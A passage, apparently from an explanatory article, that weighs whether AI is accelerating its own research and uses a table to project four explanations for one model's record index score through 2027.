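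But research also gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. Cotra points out that AI would have to help more and more just to maintain a faster pace, because the human workforce is growing no faster than before. A feedback loop could therefore exist even while the index rises in a straight line. We can infer little from the public line since 2024 about whether AI's share of the research has grown.

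The opposite mistake is to infer feedback from a single high score. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is consistent with at least four explanations. The table projects each one forward, assuming that Epoch AI's new scores are on the same scale as the old ones.

| What happened by November 2026 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A lucky score, with the old line unchanged | 175 | 182 |
| A one-off jump of 6 points, then 14 points a year | 181 | 188 |
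| A new constant pace of 28 points a year | 188 | 202 |
| A pace of 28 points a year that doubles every year | 191 | 214 |

By May, a few more record-setting models should be enough to distinguish between the first three. The constant faster pace and the feedback loop will still be only 3 points apart by then, which is about the uncertainty of a single score, and telling them apart will probably take until late 2027.
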